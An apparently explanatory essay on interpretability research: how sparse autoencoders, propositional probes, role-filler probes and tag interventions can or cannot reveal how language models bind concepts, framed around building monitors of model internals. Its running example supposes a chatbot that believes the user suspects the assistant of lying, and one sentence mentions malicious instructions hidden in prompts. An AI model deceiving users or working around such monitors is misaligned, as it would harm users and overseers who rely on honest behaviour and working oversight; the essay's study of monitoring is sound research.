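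A feature labelled "red square" doesn't necessarily show that the network has bound red to square. Suppose the network represents a scene by adding up vectors for red, square, blue and circle. Scene A, which has a red square and a blue circle, then gets the same vector as scene B, which has a red circle and a blue square. An autoencoder can rebuild this vector equally well from "red square" and "blue circle" features or from "red circle" and "blue square" features. It always produces the same features for the same vector, so if it uses the first pair, the "red square" feature will be active for scene B too. Such a feature is therefore evidence of binding only if it is inactive when red and square belong to different objects.

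*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) considers how "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" might share one feature for yellow, with other features representing the rest of each concept. If those other features represent only "head" and "throat", then a bird with a yellow head and a black throat activates the same features as one with a black head and a yellow throat, so the set of active features doesn't show which part is yellow.

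### New combinations of familiar concepts

A monitor should also work when familiar concepts occur together for the first time. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (*Stop Probing, Start Coding*, 2026) tested this on artificial data, where they knew the true concepts and their directions. Each vector combined a few active concepts and had fewer entries than there were concepts in total. In the simplest version, the training data paired the first concept with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. They then tested the methods on the missing pair.

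With this arrangement, if "lying" had always occurred with "user" in training, an autoencoder could take a shortcut by learning a direction that mixes the two, and would then fail on a text about an assistant who lies.

The researchers compared four types of sparse autoencoder with a slower method called *sparse coding*. An autoencoder uses one fixed formula to work out which features are active in any vector. Sparse coding runs a new search for each vector to find a small set of directions that rebuilds it. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each method's features to predict whether one concept was strongly present.

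When sparse coding used the true directions, the classifier was about 97 per cent accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts, so the information was still in the vectors. The autoencoders' features did no better overall than the original vectors, and more training data didn't solve the problem.

To find out why, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the directions the autoencoders had learned but replaced the fixed formula with sparse coding's search. This barely helped, and they concluded that the main problem was the directions themselves, many of which were substantially wrong. When sparse coding learned its own directions, it worked well with up to about 500 concepts, where it reached 92 per cent accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83 per cent for a probe on the original vectors. With 5,000 concepts, its directions were also mostly wrong.

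The methods differ much less on real language models. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.8 per cent for sparse coding, 95.6 per cent for the original vectors and 94.6 per cent for a sparse autoencoder. These tasks didn't test new combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations in natural text. The failure on new combinations is therefore well established only for artificial data.

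Better dictionary learning would correct mistakes in the list of active concepts, but it wouldn't add the pairings.

### A yellow shovel has a different list

In real models, the list of features can change even when a text only describes the same kind of object in more detail. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) argues that a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if features simply add up, changing "This is a shovel" to "This is a yellow shovel" should add some features and remove none. Autoencoders with large enough dictionaries came close to this in a toy model with 70 known features.

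For the test on language models, they wrote 200 sequences that began with a noun and added up to five compatible adjectives. They recorded the features active at the noun each time and calculated

share lost = (features active for the noun alone but not for the longer phrase) / (features active for the noun alone)

The share was typically between 20 and 60 per cent. It grew with the number of adjectives, and often with layer depth. The main results come from a small version of Gemma 3, but the pattern was broadly similar in models with up to 27 billion parameters.

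When Bolik and colleagues applied the same autoencoder to earlier layers, they found that up to about 60 per cent of the features missing from the middle layers had been active there. At the noun, most of these features had faded to nearly zero rather than becoming strongly negative, so the adjective doesn't seem to have actively suppressed them.

Crosstalk between overlapping directions probably can't explain losses this large. *Feature absorption*, where a specific feature, such as one for yellow shovels, replaces a general one, is another possible cause, but autoencoders designed to reduce it showed a similar pattern. In an automatic test, the lost features' labels also predicted their activity slightly less well, so current labels may describe these features poorly.

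A researcher can't identify an object by the set of features active at its name, because a fuller description changes that set even when nothing happens to the object. The change doesn't mean that the network has lost information about the shovel. The count covers every feature active at the noun, including some that may help predict the next word, and an adjective could change that prediction. The study tested only adjectives before nouns, so other ways of adding detail might have different effects.

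### Curved features

Single directions may be the wrong units. A property like temperature varies continuously, and networks often represent such properties along curves or curved surfaces, called *manifolds*. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* examined how autoencoders deal with them. On artificial data containing spheres, doughnuts and other shapes, the autoencoders sometimes assigned a separate feature to every point of a shape and sometimes used a few shared features as coordinates. The result in real networks was between these two, with each feature covering a region of the shape. For instance, a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" was active at one end of a temperature curve, and one for extreme heat was active at the other.

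To recover whole curves, Goodfire grouped features whose activity was statistically related across many inputs, and found a variety of such structures in Llama 3.1 8B. For continuous properties, this improves on examining features one by one, which would not reveal that cold and heat are ends of the same scale.

But a better code for a property doesn't determine which object has it. Imagine a network that arranges hues in a circle, with red at 0 degrees, yellow at 60 and green at 120. Red is then (1, 0), green is about (−0.5, 0.87) and yellow is about (0.5, 0.87). If the network adds the vectors for a red square and a green circle, the part for hue is

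(1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87)

This is the point that represents yellow. The sum has lost the pairing of colours and shapes, and it also contains a colour that neither object has. Separate directions for red and green would at least have preserved both colours. To avoid the problem, the network needs something besides the circle, such as a separate position for each object or a multiplication of hue by role.

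Grouping features by their activity across many inputs doesn't show which features belong to the same object either. It can find a relation that recurs in thousands of texts, such as the one between cold and heat, but red and square may belong together in only one picture.

### Propositional interpretability

Chalmers calls the search for a network's concepts *conceptual interpretability*. He argues that we also need *propositional interpretability*, which would identify the network's *propositional attitudes*, states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. His central challenge, *thought logging*, is to build a system that records a network's most relevant attitudes over time.

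For the chatbot, such a log might record that the model believes the user suspects the assistant of lying. Unlike the list of four features, this entry combines the concepts into a statement and gives the model's attitude to it. We would expect the model to behave quite differently if it only supposed that the user was suspicious, in order to plan for the possibility, or if the user's suspicion were its goal.

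Chalmers counts map-like and picture-like states as what he calls generalised propositional attitudes, as long as they represent the world as being some way, so the network doesn't need to store anything like sentences. He also prefers words like "model" and "goal" where "belief" and "desire" would raise the question of whether AI systems have minds.

The closest existing method is the propositional probe, which matches words by their binding tags. It should pair "Greg" with "nurse", not "physicist", when given the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." According to *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, probes trained on simple English sentences also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. The statements they decoded still fit the text in three settings where the models' answers did not, including one with malicious instructions hidden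 in the prompt.

In the unpublished draft *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, the philosopher Tsvetkov objects that these methods may have found only unbound concepts. A probe for the Othello board might combine separate information about a tile's place and colour, so the complete statement would exist only in the probe. She doesn't think interventions settle the matter. If a network has separate features for "chest" and "key" that tend to occur together, altering one could change its answer about whether the chest contains the key, even if nothing joins them in a statement. She compares tags to putting the same label on two files, which doesn't merge the files. She would want evidence of *structural binding*, in which the network combines the concepts into a single representation.

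She is right about probes and about interventions on a single concept, but her argument doesn't extend to interventions on tags. Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags without changing the vectors for Alice, Bob and the countries, and the model switched its answers. If the answers depended only on which concepts tend to occur together, the swap should have made no difference. Two files with the same label are still separate, but if a program always uses the label to find the second file, the label in effect joins them, and it isn't clear what merging them would add.

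She also observes that a shared tag links Greg to "nurse" but contains nothing that stands for *works as*, so the probe has to supply the relation. This point is harder to answer. The problem is minor when only one relation makes sense, but it is serious for the chatbot, because a tag shared by "user", "assistant" and "suspects" would put all three in the same situation without indicating who suspects whom.

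Friedman and Duede (2026) argue more broadly, in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, that attempts to match internal features with beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that interpretation has to start from behaviour. This seems most persuasive for attitudes. A tag might show that the network connects the user with suspicion, but a researcher would have to look at the model's later behaviour to find out whether it believes this or merely supposes it.

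### Methods that could find bindings

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate several ways a feature-based explanation can fail. A researcher may decode information that the network doesn't use. A component may affect the output without doing the job the researcher has in mind. And even if we know what each component does, we may not know how they work together. The paper also recommends treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis, partly because autoencoders trained separately on the same network can produce different features. We can therefore conclude little about the network if one autoencoder's dictionary has no feature for "user under suspicion".

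*Quadratic probes*, which multiply entries of the activation vector together, can test whether the vector contains information about the pairing. For the chatbot, a researcher could train one on conversations in which all four concepts are always present and only the direction of suspicion varies, so that the probe couldn't succeed by detecting the concepts alone. But because the probe does the multiplying, Tsvetkov's objection applies, and the probe's success wouldn't show that the network ever combines the information.

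*Role-filler probes* are better suited to relations with a direction. For suspicion, they have one vector for the role of suspecting, another for the role of being suspected, and a shared set of vectors for whoever fills either role. A good test would train the probe without examples in which the assistant is suspected, then check whether it can recognise the assistant in that role. The probes that Dawlah and colleagues trained on a few pairs of people did badly on a new pair, so a failure would be weak evidence unless the probe had been trained on many more pairs.

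*Interventions on tags or roles* can show whether the network uses the pairing. The researcher would estimate what distinguishes the two roles, swap it between "user" and "assistant", and ask the model questions. If the network uses the pairing, its answer to "Who is under suspicion?" should change, but its answer to "Of what?" should still be "lying". The second prediction matters because a clumsy edit could change both answers. Hu and colleagues add that later parts of a network sometimes compensate for damage to earlier ones, so an edit with no effect doesn't prove that the edited part was irrelevant.

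All three methods require the researcher to suspect a particular binding first. By contrast, an autoencoder can find things nobody thought to look for, and Wattenberg and Viégas suggest extending this to relations by training one on the differences between the vectors at two positions instead of on the vectors themselves. If the vectors for the person who suspects and the person under suspicion always differed in the same direction, the autoencoder could learn that difference as a feature for "suspects". This wouldn't work for shared tags, because subtraction cancels them: (red + t₁) − (square + t₁) = red − square. For those, the monitor would have to compare the tag parts of the vectors directly, as propositional probes do.
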